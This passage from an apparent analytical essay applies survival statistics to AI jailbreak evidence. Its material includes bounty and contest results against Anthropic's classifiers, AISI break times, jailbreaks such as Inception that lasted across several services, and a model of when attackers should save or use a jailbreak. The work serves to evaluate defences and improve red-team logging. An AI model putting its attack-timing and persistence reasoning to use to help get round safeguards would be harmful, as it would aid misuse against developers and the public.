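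The price per test looks wrong for Grok too. With a pool of 1,000 and 103 tests per variant, $14,200 implies about 41 cents per test. But Timm and colleagues spent about $3,650 on Grok's random variants (63 jailbreaks at an average of $58 each), which paid for at least 40,000 tests at no more than nine cents each. At that price, the formula would put Grok's lower bound for biology between about $240, if every variant failed the screen, and $3,100, if every variant passed.

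To claim that prices vary more than a hundredfold, FAR.AI compares this lower bound with an average spend calculated in a different way. Success rates are a safer comparison. Random variants were universal 6.3% of the time on Grok 4.5 and, by the rule of three, at most 0.3% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates differ by a factor of at least about 21, and they don't depend on what each company charges for access. A developer could raise the price of a jailbreak by charging more per query, without improving its safeguards.

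Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, but even a correct lower bound would apply only to the expected cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If the success share is 0.3% and the expected cost is $14,200, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding before spending that much. Half of attackers would succeed for less than about $9,800, and one in 20 for less than about $730. Early success would be rarer if the success share were lower, but no number of failures in the test can rule out early success.

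The rule of three also assumes that every attempt is drawn independently from the same pool, but an adaptive attacker's attempts are neither independent nor limited to that pool. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching against a live model is expensive. They note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the models for which the leaderboard gives only lower bounds.

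## Red-team campaigns and bounties with human attackers

Human red-teamers can supply the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out of its leaderboard. But they are slow and expensive, and even a campaign of several thousand hours may produce only one or two breaks, or none.

### Ten minutes against seven hours

The best-known timings come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) calls this a 40-fold increase. The figure is based on one jailbreak of each model, both by the same team. Davies, who works on that team, calls the time it takes to attack a model "a pretty rough metric".

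Suppose that each model has a constant hazard, so that its break times follow an exponential distribution. With one observed time *T* for each model and true mean times μ,

$$\Pr\left(\frac{T_2/\mu_2}{T_1/\mu_1}\le r\right)=\frac{r}{1+r}$$

The ratio on the left falls between 1/39 and 39 in 95% of cases. Dividing and multiplying the observed ratio of 42 by 39 therefore gives a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 1,640 for the true ratio. Davies also gave rough times for two other comparisons, and their intervals include 1:

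| Comparison | Times | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes / over 7 hours | 42 | 1.1 to 1,640 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes / 5 hours | 30 | 0.8 to 1,170 |
| Recent models from two providers | 30 minutes / 5 hours | 10 | 0.3 to 390 |

Five breaks per model with the same average times would narrow the first interval to between 11 and 156. The interval also assumes that break times are exponentially distributed. If the hazard instead rose in proportion to the time spent, break times would vary less, and the interval from one break per model would be 6.7 to 262. One break time per model isn't enough to tell which assumption is better.

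AISI presents the pair as an example and acknowledges that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and types of misuse are measured. The choice of example can matter a lot. If a team timed one break on each of ten equally robust systems, each with a constant hazard of being broken, the slowest break would have an even chance of taking at least 39 times as long as the quickest.

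There are still good reasons to think the newer model was harder to jailbreak. AISI links the progress to safeguards that several companies had added, and the older model was jailbroken with an attack that was already public. But the seven hours include the time spent inventing a new attack, whereas the 10 minutes leave out the time it took to invent the public one. The comparison is fair for an attacker who knows the public jailbreaks, but it overstates how much harder the newer model was to attack from scratch.

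By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. No test was therefore censored, meaning that none ended with the defence unbroken, but this result doesn't show how quickly the defences failed. Protection was also uneven within a single system. Some malicious requests got an answer without any jailbreak, even in categories the developer had tried to protect.

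In a newer test, on cyber misuse, AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026). If the hourly chance of a break is constant, this single result gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 237 hours for the mean time to a jailbreak. It can't be added to the trend for biological misuse, because companies protect the two domains differently. The six hours also apply to safeguards that OpenAI has since updated, and a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version.

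### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic has run much larger campaigns against its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and answers for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first, a two-month bounty programme. Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten target questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions.

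They counted 183 participants as active, meaning that the person had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked at least three. To estimate how long these people had worked, the researchers divided time into intervals of equal length *d* and counted the intervals in which each person sent at least one query:

$$\hat H=d\times\text{number of active intervals}$$

Sharma and colleagues chose *d* to match the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave an estimated total of 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is therefore a cautious figure, although the researchers warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

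The number of breaks depends heavily on the definition. In the first bounty, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Counting these as breaks would raise the bounty's total from zero to nine, or 1.9 per 1,000 hours. This threshold is close to the one Cunningham and colleagues used for high-risk vulnerabilities in the later campaigns (more than five of eight).

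Some of the nine may have been judge errors. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the grading, with answers that earned points for detail but would be much less useful to an attacker. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

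Another report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers excluded it because it relied on a software error that let text through after the classifier had flagged it. Excluding it is reasonable if the aim is to measure how long it takes to break the classifier, but someone attacking the whole system would have had a working jailbreak.

The questions also varied in difficulty. The hardest was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. A universal jailbreak has to work on the hardest questions too, so the choice of questions can change how long a break takes even if the defence stays the same. The defence was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

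### Open contests

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. For the first five days nobody passed all eight. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants did. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and a second to be a borderline case. The other two didn't meet the contest's criteria for universality. The week therefore had one, two or four breaks, depending on whether the count includes the borderline case and the non-universal methods.

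The number of hours also depends on which users are counted. Anthropic's main figures are 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours, but these cover only people who passed at least one question, according to a footnote in Anthropic's post. The full group of 13,960 users made more than 800,000 chats and spent over 10,000 hours. One universal jailbreak is a rate of 0.27 per 1,000 hours using the first total and at most 0.10 using the second.

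Counting only the hours of people who had some success helps exclude casual visitors, but it also leaves out a skilled attacker who spent 20 hours stuck on the first question. It would be better to decide whose hours count using information from before the contest, such as experience, rather than results.

The 339 users averaged about 11 hours each, while the other 13,600 spent around half an hour each. The 6,000 or so hours added by the larger group are therefore weak evidence about what a patient attacker could do.

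If four independent successes were equally likely to come at any time during the week, the chance of all four coming in the last two days would be 0.7%. The hazard per day probably rose, although the classifiers didn't change. Participants may have learned how the system worked, and passing eight questions takes time even without learning. They may also have been motivated by the prizes Anthropic announced on the third day, which were $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

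The automated judge could have delayed some successes, because it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, and most affected users submitted again. But participants got quicker feedback than real attackers, who would have to test harmful instructions in practice.

Contests can be much larger. AISI reports that a contest it ran with Gray Swan to attack AI agents found 62,000 vulnerabilities. Estimating a hazard requires data on failed attempts as well as successes. For a survival analysis, every submission needs a time, a target and an anonymous participant code. Analysts could then find each person's first success against each target and treat those who never succeeded as censored.

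AISI used attacks from the contest to compare models and found that scores on a benchmark of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The comparison used the average success rate of selected attacks, so it shows how well those attacks work across models, but not how long a person would take to break each model.

### Four systems and 21 breaks

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the classifiers by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query. The exact 95% intervals below are calculated from their counts, assuming that breaks are independent and arrive at a constant rate.

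| System | Breaks | Queries | Breaks per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

They describe the production system as the most robust of the four. Its rate is 3.7 times lower than the first system's, but the 95% interval for this ratio runs from 0.6 to 157. A test of whether all four systems have the same rate gives a p-value of about 0.27, so these counts alone don't show that any system is more robust than another. The evidence that the production system needs less computation is much stronger. It adds 3.5% as much computation as the first system does, and it refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

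A campaign needs about 16 breaks per system to estimate the ratio of two systems' break rates to within a factor of two. The production system had one break in an estimated 1,736 hours. At that rate, 16 breaks would take roughly 28,000 hours.

The campaigns also differed in ways that could have changed the rates. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes, and stopped deducting queries from a credit allowance. People tend to send more queries when they don't use up credits, which can lower the number of breaks per query even if the defence has not improved. The maximum prize rose to $35,000, but rewards for less universal attacks fell, so participants may have reported fewer jailbreaks that worked on only six or seven of the eight questions, which count as breaks in the table.

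Query counts and hours measured very different things in these campaigns. Testers of the production system sent about 114 queries per estimated hour, or one every 32 seconds, which suggests that many used automation. An attacker using a script can send thousands of queries to test one idea, while another may send ten after a day of thought.

The paper also reports how long successful attackers took. Four jailbreaks got the first system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. Only one did so for the exchange classifier, and its finder reported 100 hours of work. Like Topol's medians, these figures leave out everyone who failed. The production system's only break came after 30 hours of work, while testers spent 1,736 hours on the system in total. Both the successful attacker's effort and the total effort are useful to know.

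Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system's minimum discovery time, 30 hours, is the longest of any system. But a minimum tends to be shorter when there are more breaks, and the production system had only one, compared with 13 for the first system. If discovery times followed the same distribution in both systems, the production system's single time would exceed the shortest of the first system's times in 93% of cases. The paper acknowledges that measures like this depend on the amount of testing, and uses the rate per query as its main result.

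### What 3,000 hours without a break rules out

Developers often describe a defence as having withstood thousands of hours of testing. If hours are interchangeable and none of *H* hours produced a break, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/*H* on the hourly rate of breaks. For 3,000 hours, the bound is one break per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a week as busy as Anthropic's public demo would produce about ten breaks.

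The bound's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the estimated hours. The first bounty had no breaks under its strict criterion, which gives a bound of 0.63 breaks per 1,000 hours at the central estimate of 4,720 hours. The bound ranges from 0.40 to 0.92 over the 90% interval for the hours.

A more serious problem is that hours are not interchangeable. Suppose that a universal jailbreak requires eight steps in sequence, and that each step takes an exponential time averaging 10 hours. One attacker then needs 80 hours on average, and the chance of being unsuccessful after *t* hours is

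$$S(t)=e^{-t/10}\sum_{j=0}^{7}\frac{(t/10)^j}{j!}$$

The hazard starts at zero, because nobody can finish all eight steps instantly, and rises as attackers make progress. The table shows what happens when equally skilled attackers work separately against the same defence and split 3,000 hours in different ways. Attackers who succeed stop there, even if they have hours left.

| Attackers and maximum hours each | Chance that one attacker succeeds | Expected breaks |
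|---|---|---|
| 300 attackers, 10 hours | 0.001% | 0.003 |
| 75 attackers, 40 hours | 5% | 3.8 |
| 30 attackers, 100 hours | 78% | 23 |

The first campaign would almost certainly produce no breaks in 3,000 hours. Concluding that the hazard was below one break per 1,000 hours would badly underestimate the risk from an attacker who kept going for 100 hours. If the hazard were constant, with the same average of 80 hours to a break, the expected number of breaks in the first campaign would be 35, so its result would be very informative. The result's relevance to longer attacks depends on how the hazard changes after the tenth hour, when nobody in that campaign was still attacking.

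Active participants in the first bounty averaged 26 hours of work, but the only jailbreak that got answers to every question despite the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The average doesn't show how many people worked much longer, so organisers need to publish the number of attackers still working at 10, 50 and 100 hours.

Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose that one participant in 100 is an expert who needs 50 hours on average and that the others never succeed. If 300 people work for 10 hours each, the three experts contribute at most 30 hours in total and have a 55% chance of finding no break. The group's average hazard starts at only 0.2 per 1,000 hours, which satisfies the bound, but an expert's is 20 per 1,000 hours.

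The two-stage classifier is a real example of this difference. Participants in the bounty sent 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got every question answered in enough detail. Yet Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks of the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. More hours from the same participants might not have revealed this weakness.

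Anthropic states that testers spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. Because the testers included government bodies and outside firms, this is somewhat stronger evidence than a similar total from the public. But the total does not show whether a few experts each worked for hundreds of hours or many testers each worked for a few days. In the second case, the result would be weak evidence about what an expert could find after a hundred hours.

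### Attackers who give up

Most campaigns allow people to leave whenever they want, which can make the censoring informative. The bias can go in either direction.

Suppose a campaign lasts 50 hours, half of the attackers have a constant hazard of success of 0.02 per hour, and the other half can never succeed. In the second and third rows of the table, everyone in one of these groups leaves after 10 hours unless they have already succeeded.

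| Who leaves after 10 hours | Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share who succeed by 50 hours | Breaks per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32% | 7.7 |
| Those who can't succeed | 59% | 15.2 |
| Those who can | 9% | 3.1 |

The true share is 32% in every row. The defence looks weaker than it is when attackers who have no chance of succeeding get discouraged and leave, and stronger than it is when skilled attackers leave for better-paid work. The first bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, so skilled people may well have had better offers.

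Attackers who leave a campaign early can bias its results, and recruiting more people who behave in the same way doesn't remove this bias. One remedy is to weight the attackers who stay. For example, if half of the attackers with no progress by hour 10 leave, each of the other half counts as two from then on. This works only if the records explain why people leave, but they may not, because two attackers with the same record of failed attempts may have very different private views of their chances.

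A simpler check is to calculate the result under extreme assumptions about the people who left. In the second row of the table, assuming that none of them would have succeeded gives 32%, the correct share, and assuming that all of them would have gives 82%. This wide range shows how much the conclusion depends on people the campaign stopped observing.

### Prizes and shared discoveries

Prizes affect who takes part, how long they stay and what they look for. In the public demo, prize money became available on the third day, so the hazards before and after the announcement may reflect different levels of effort. Analysts can compare attackers' hazards before and after such a change, but they also have to account for people who join because of it. Someone who joins on the fourth day couldn't have found a jailbreak on the first, so they should enter the calculation only when they join.

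A prize for the first success gives the other attackers less reason to continue once somebody has won it, so one person's success can censor everyone else's results. Paying per report partly avoids this. But the first bounty paid out once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, and Sharma and colleagues note that people might have found stronger attacks with enough incentive. The time to a break that earns payment can therefore be much shorter than the time to one that yields a fully useful answer.

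Participants may also share what they learn. If one person finds a method and passes it to three others, the campaign records four breaks but contains only one independent discovery. An interval that treats the four breaks as independent will be too narrow. Over 3,700 hours, the 95% interval would be 0.3 to 2.8 breaks per 1,000 hours if all four were independent, but 0.007 to 1.5 discoveries per 1,000 hours if they all came from one discovery.

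Whether participants should be allowed to share attacks depends on what the test is meant to measure. To estimate how long one isolated attacker needs to break the defence, testers should keep participants apart. A developer worried about an online community should let participants collaborate in teams and count each team as one attacker, so ten teams provide ten observations regardless of their size.

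### What a campaign should log

A useful log records failed attackers in as much detail as successful ones. Without the failed attackers' hours and reasons for stopping, analysts can't calculate how many people were still attacking when each break occurred.

| Record | Use in the analysis |
|---|---|
| Each attacker's start date, working sessions and last activity | Counts those still attacking at each hour |
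| Reason for stopping, collected when the person leaves | Separates deadlines from discouragement, lost prizes and bans |
| Experience before the campaign and earlier work on similar defences | Compares attackers of similar skill |
| Time, target question and result of every attempt, and whether it was automated | Allows hours and attempts to be compared, and shows progress before a break |
| Feedback, prizes and access rules in force, with the date of each change | Separates changes in effort from changes in the defence |
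| Where each successful method came from, and who worked together | Groups breaks that depend on one discovery |
| Scores for every submitted answer, with human checks of reported breaks | Allows breaks to be recounted under another definition |

Activity logs miss time spent thinking or writing code, while surveys depend on memory. A short work diary for a random sample of participants could calibrate both. Testers should also collect the diary from people who have given up, since their hours are otherwise the most likely to go unrecorded.

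Developers can avoid some of these problems by paying attackers for a fixed number of hours, whether they succeed or not, and offering a prize on top. If 20 experts agree to work for up to 100 hours each and nearly all do, the campaign directly measures how long the defence survives, up to the hundredth hour. To compare two defences, testers should randomly assign attackers of similar experience to each and keep the questions, access and prizes the same.

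If none of 20 independent experts succeeds within 100 hours, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a similar expert would succeed in that time is 14%. This bound doesn't assume a constant hazard or depend on how many queries the experts sent per hour.

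## Observation of deployed systems as jailbreaks spread and are patched

A red-team campaign ends on a set date, but attackers can keep working on a deployed model for as long as it is available. Calendar time is therefore the natural measure for deployed systems. Two lifetimes matter, that of a defence, from its release to the first break, and that of a jailbreak, from its discovery until a patch stops it.

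A defence can go a long time before its first jailbreak and still leave attackers with a working jailbreak for more of the year than a defence that breaks sooner. Suppose attackers break one model on its first day and again about once a month, but the developer patches every jailbreak within a day. A second model isn't broken for six months, but its developer then leaves the jailbreak unpatched for the rest of the year. The second defence lasted far longer, but attackers had a working jailbreak against it for about six months, compared with about 12 days for the first.

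A defence lasts from its release until someone first breaks it. The release date is public, but the date of the first break is uncertain because the finder may not report it for months. A jailbreak lasts from its discovery until it is patched, and both dates are uncertain because the developer may not announce the patch either.

People can also disagree about whether a break occurred. In June 2026, days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to it, and the company disabled the model for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, but said the demonstration it reviewed had identified only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the order followed a report by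 Amazon, whose researchers had also obtained one exploit. The model returned with a classifier aimed at the reported technique. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic, responding to another reported jailbreak, said it had no evidence that anyone had got past its strongest safeguards. The defence lasted a few days if any bypass counts as a break, but it survived both incidents if only a universal jailbreak counts.

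The threshold for counting a jailbreak as a break can also change over time. Under Anthropic's draft severity framework, as IT Brief New Zealand explains, a jailbreak is severe only if it provides more than widely available tools do or makes a harmful task substantially easier. Finding a particular software flaw would have helped attackers greatly before the flaw became public, but doesn't help them now. The same jailbreak could therefore count as a break in March but not in September. To keep the threshold constant, a study can judge every jailbreak against the tools available on one fixed date, such as the date of the model's release.

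### How long jailbreaks last

In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and all of them worked (Fortune, 2025). By May 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every harmful request sent without a jailbreak. But *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak FAR.AI reused from DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. Nobody can patch downloaded copies of an open-weight model such as V4-Pro, so counting how many later versions a jailbreak still works on is more useful than measuring how long a patch takes.

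The longest documented case for a closed model is a jailbreak called Inception. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The centre, which coordinates reports of security flaws, began notifying developers on 6 March 2025. *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), by Kuszmar, the researcher who found Inception, describes it and other jailbreaks that worked across nearly all major models. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had marked Inception as resolved, but Kuszmar found the same prompts worked on Claude a few days before the company's stock-market debut in November 2026.

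That was about 20 months after the notification. However, it was one researcher's retest, reported at second hand, and nobody has published a record of the months in between. The jailbreak may have worked throughout, or a patch may have stopped it until a later change made it work again. In an older study covered by Futurism, another jailbreak still worked on many leading models more than seven months after it was discovered.

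Some fixes have been much faster. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found an attack on ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that it fixed the problem in one business day. The security company Aurascape reported another flaw in ChatGPT's agent on 4 August 2025, and OpenAI patched it within two weeks. The first attack relied partly on ordinary software vulnerabilities, and the second flaw was in the environment where the agent ran. Engineers can often fix such problems by changing a few lines of code, which may not be possible when a model has learned the wrong boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

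These cases don't show how long a jailbreak typically lasts. Developers have a reason to announce quick fixes, and researchers have a reason to announce old jailbreaks that still work, so probably neither group would publicize a jailbreak that was patched after three months. The cases also leave out jailbreaks fixed before release. VentureBeat reports that red teams found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI used findings from testing to make fixes before launch.

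Testers also need several attempts to tell whether a patch has worked. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) sampled ten responses to each jailbreak prompt, and nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score. If a jailbreak works on 30% of attempts, it has a 70% chance of failing a single retest even without a patch, but only a 3% chance of failing ten in a row.

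### The half-life model

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on when attackers should use what they find, assumes that jailbreaks decay like radioactive atoms. Let *h* be the half-life in months (in this section, λ stands for the hazard). The chance that a jailbreak still works after *t* months is

$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

This is a constant hazard of $\lambda=\ln 2/h$. A half-life of 12 months, for example, means a hazard of 5.8% per month.

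Waiting also has an advantage, because newer models can do more for the attacker. The essay assumes that the value of a working jailbreak rises by one unit each time model capabilities double. If that takes τ months, the expected value of waiting *t* months is

$$U(t)=2^{-t/h}\left(1+\frac{t}{\tau}\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to use the jailbreak:

$$t^*=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right)$$

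The essay sets τ at 4.3 months, which the evaluation group METR measured as the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can complete. If a jailbreak's half-life is 12 months, the attacker should wait 13 months before using it. The jailbreak then has a 47% chance of still working and would be worth four times as much, so waiting raises its expected value by 90%. If the half-life is below three months, the attacker should use it at once.

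The result depends heavily on how attackers value time and capability. The model doesn't discount later rewards, but an attacker who valued success 5% less for every month of delay would wait five months instead of 13. If the value of a jailbreak doubled whenever capabilities doubled, an attacker with a half-life above 4.3 months would never have a reason to stop waiting. According to the essay, value could grow faster or slower than assumed.

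A constant decay rate is also doubtful. It would mean that a jailbreak's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. If the half-life were one month, only about one jailbreak in a million would last 20 months, and if it were 12 months, fewer than 3% would stop working within two weeks. The published cases are too few and too varied to fit a curve, but a mixture of short-lived and long-lived jailbreaks seems more plausible than a single half-life.

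A mixture of short-lived and long-lived jailbreaks can change the best strategy. Suppose half of all jailbreaks have a half-life of one month and the other half 24 months, and the attacker can't tell which kind they have. Half of the mixture stops working within 3.4 months, and using that figure as *h*, the formula gives a wait of less than three weeks. The best plan is actually to wait 30 months, which has an expected value of 1.68, compared with 1 for using the jailbreak immediately. After the first few months, nearly all the jailbreaks that still work are long-lived. The same selection effect makes the hazard fall when some requests are harder than others.

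### Why public data can look reassuring

The model's half-life, *h*, applies to a jailbreak that its finder is keeping secret. Public records mostly describe jailbreaks that people have used or reported, which developers are likely to patch sooner, so neither an attacker nor a developer can read *h* directly from those records.

Suppose attackers find 100 jailbreaks in a year, of which 80 have a half-life of one month and 20 have a half-life of 24 months. If the attackers know which kind each one is and follow the formula, they use the 80 at once and save the 20. An observer sees only the 80 short-lived ones. After 30 months, about eight of the saved jailbreaks would still work, on models far more capable than those available when the attackers found the jailbreaks.

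A drop in reported jailbreaks could thus mean that safeguards have improved or that more attackers are waiting.

It is not known how often attackers save jailbreaks for later use. The essay considers it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do, by analogy with software exploits, but offers no direct evidence. It cites Ablon and Bogart's estimate that the median time until someone else discovers and discloses the software flaw behind an exploit is about five years. With a half-life that long, the formula gives a waiting time of almost seven years, assuming capabilities keep growing at the same pace throughout.

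### When nobody knows the exact date

If testers retry a jailbreak every three months, they learn only that it stopped working at some time between two tests. Statisticians call this interval censoring. Let $a_i$ be the last test at which jailbreak *i* worked and $b_i$ the first at which it failed. For jailbreaks that still work, let $c_i$ be the latest test. The likelihood of the data is

$$L=\prod_{i\ \text{stopped}}\bigl[S(a_i)-S(b_i)\bigr]\prod_{i\ \text{still working}}S(c_i)$$

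Suppose 100 jailbreaks all work at the start, 40 have stopped working by the test at three months, another 24 have stopped by the test at six months, and 36 still work. If the hazard is constant, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the half-life is 4.1 months. If analysts instead assume that each jailbreak stopped working on the day of the test it first failed, they get 5.2 months, because they count all the time before that test as working time, even though the jailbreak may have stopped working earlier.

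Liu, Smola and colleagues (2016), in *Attributing Hacks*, used this likelihood for hacked websites. Nobody knew exactly when a site had been hacked, only the last date on which it was clean and the date on which a blacklist recorded it. Sites that never appeared on a blacklist were censored at the end of the study. The model adds up hazards from different features of a site:

$$\lambda(t,x)=w_0(t)+\sum_j x_j\,w_j(t)$$

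Here $x_j$ is 1 if the site contains feature *j*, such as a piece of code typical of certain software, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j(t)$ is the extra hazard associated with feature *j* at time *t*. Liu and colleagues penalised the total amount by which each weight changed, which produces weights that stay flat between sudden jumps. They expected jumps because the rate of hacks should change when an exploit appears or developers release a patch. On real data, the method did significantly better than a Cox model.

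For jailbreaks, the features could include the classifier version or whether a model shares safeguards with an older one. The weight for a classifier version would rise sharply after a public jailbreak exploited it and fall after a patch. The main obstacle is that there may be too few independent targets to estimate many weights, since Gray Swan's tracker covers 54 models and models from the same developer often share safeguards.

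Liu and colleagues describe hackers who keep an exploit private while many sites are vulnerable, then sell or publish it once few remain. Less skilled attackers then use it in a second wave. If jailbreakers behave similarly, the hazard could jump long after the original discovery, even if the defence has not changed.

### Jailbreaks that disappear before anyone notices

A list of public jailbreaks will miss many that developers patch quickly. Statisticians call this left truncation, meaning that a case enters the data only if it lasts long enough for somebody to notice it.

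Suppose that 100 jailbreaks appear each year at a steady rate, and that 60 of them last two weeks and 40 last a year. On an average day, about two of the short-lived ones and 40 of the long-lived ones work. A researcher who collects every working jailbreak on one day would find that about 95% of them are long-lived, even though only 40% of the jailbreaks that appear are.

The usual correction is to count a jailbreak as under observation only from the day the researcher first notices it, which excludes it from the number at risk before that day in the Kaplan-Meier calculation. However, if researchers notice no jailbreak until it is at least a month old, the corrected curve describes only what happens after the first month. To learn about earlier patches, they would need the developer's records or would have to monitor places where attackers share new methods.

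Left truncation makes jailbreaks look more durable than they are, while attackers saving their best jailbreaks for later makes them look less durable. Nobody has measured either effect, so analysts can't assume that the two cancel out.

### Repeated breaks and patches

The time to the first break ignores everything that happens afterwards. A deployed defence goes through a series of breaks and patches, which survival analysts call recurrent events. If there is never more than one working jailbreak at a time, the long-run share of time during which the model is exposed is

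$$\text{share exposed}=\frac{\text{mean time to patch}}{\text{mean time to next break}+\text{mean time to patch}}$$

If each patch holds for 60 days and each break takes 10 days to patch, the model is exposed 14% of the time. Patching in five days instead reduces the share to 7.7%, as does doubling the time between a patch and the next break to 120 days. A test that reports only the first break would detect the stronger defence but not the faster patching. Faster patching, however, leaves the model with about twice as many breaks per year as the stronger defence does.

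The formula doesn't hold if several jailbreaks work at once, because patching one doesn't end the exposure. Old problems can also return. *Okara* (2026), a study of flaws that let attackers intercept Android apps' encrypted traffic, found that the flaws came back after a fix in 39% of cases. It observed the apps in three-month slots, so it would miss a flaw that a developer fixed and reintroduced within one slot. A similar study of jailbreaks should record whether each break uses a new method, a variation on an old one, or a method that a previous patch had stopped. Each patch also changes the defence, so analysts can't treat the times between successive breaks as repeated measurements of the same system.

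A defence can lapse without being attacked. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA*, reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for eleven months on platforms used by its contractors. A log of jailbreaks would not record this lapse. Regular automated checks that the safeguards are running would measure such lapses much better than reports from attackers.

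### Bans that end the attack first

An account ban can stop an attacker before a break. Bans and breaks are then competing risks, since whichever comes first prevents the other from happening on that account. The probability of a break by time *t* is

$$F_{\text{break}}(t)=\int_0^t S(u)\,\lambda_{\text{break}}(u)\,du$$

where *S*(*u*) is the chance that neither a break nor a ban has happened by time *u*.

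Suppose an attacker faces a daily hazard of 0.02 for a break and 0.08 for an account ban. The attacker has a 19% chance of achieving a break within 30 days. If analysts treat bans as ordinary censoring, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is 45%, which is the chance of a break if there were no bans.

The more useful figure is 19% if a ban ends the attack, and close to 45% if the attacker can immediately open another account and carry on with everything they have learned. The 45% would be too low if monitoring mostly caught the attackers who were closest to succeeding.

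A jailbreak's lifetime also has competing risks, because it can end without a patch. A developer may retire the model before patching it, or a government order may make it unavailable, as happened with Fable 5. Either event ends the exposure, but neither is evidence that the developer can fix jailbreaks quickly. Outsiders could not attack Fable 5 during the suspension, so that period shouldn't count as time its defence survived.

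### What disclosure practice hides

Most of the dates these methods need are not public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Their bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks require confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already resolved. Other developers that have disclosure programmes, including Google DeepMind and Meta, exclude jailbreaks from them. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, he received only an automated reply, so the date of the report is known but the date of any fix is not.

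Anthropic now has a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the programme requires no confidentiality agreement, and researchers can publish their findings once they have coordinated the timing with the company.

Public notices can also leave out the dates when developers patched a jailbreak. In its notice on two jailbreaks, the CERT Coordination Center states that affected developers changed their services to stop them, but it gives no date for any change, so the notice can't be used to calculate any developer's time to patch. Six of the seven developers listed made no statement, and the notice lists DeepSeek as affected by the Inception jailbreak in one place and as not affected in another.

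Whether a flaw is made public can also depend on whether it has been fixed. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes flaws that researchers found in software built around a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI models to other systems. Fixes were available for all five flaws the researchers had made public, but not for many of the dozens they had disclosed privately. These are software flaws rather than jailbreaks, but if researchers wait for a fix before publishing a jailbreak, the public cases will make developers look better at patching than they are.

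### What developers could publish

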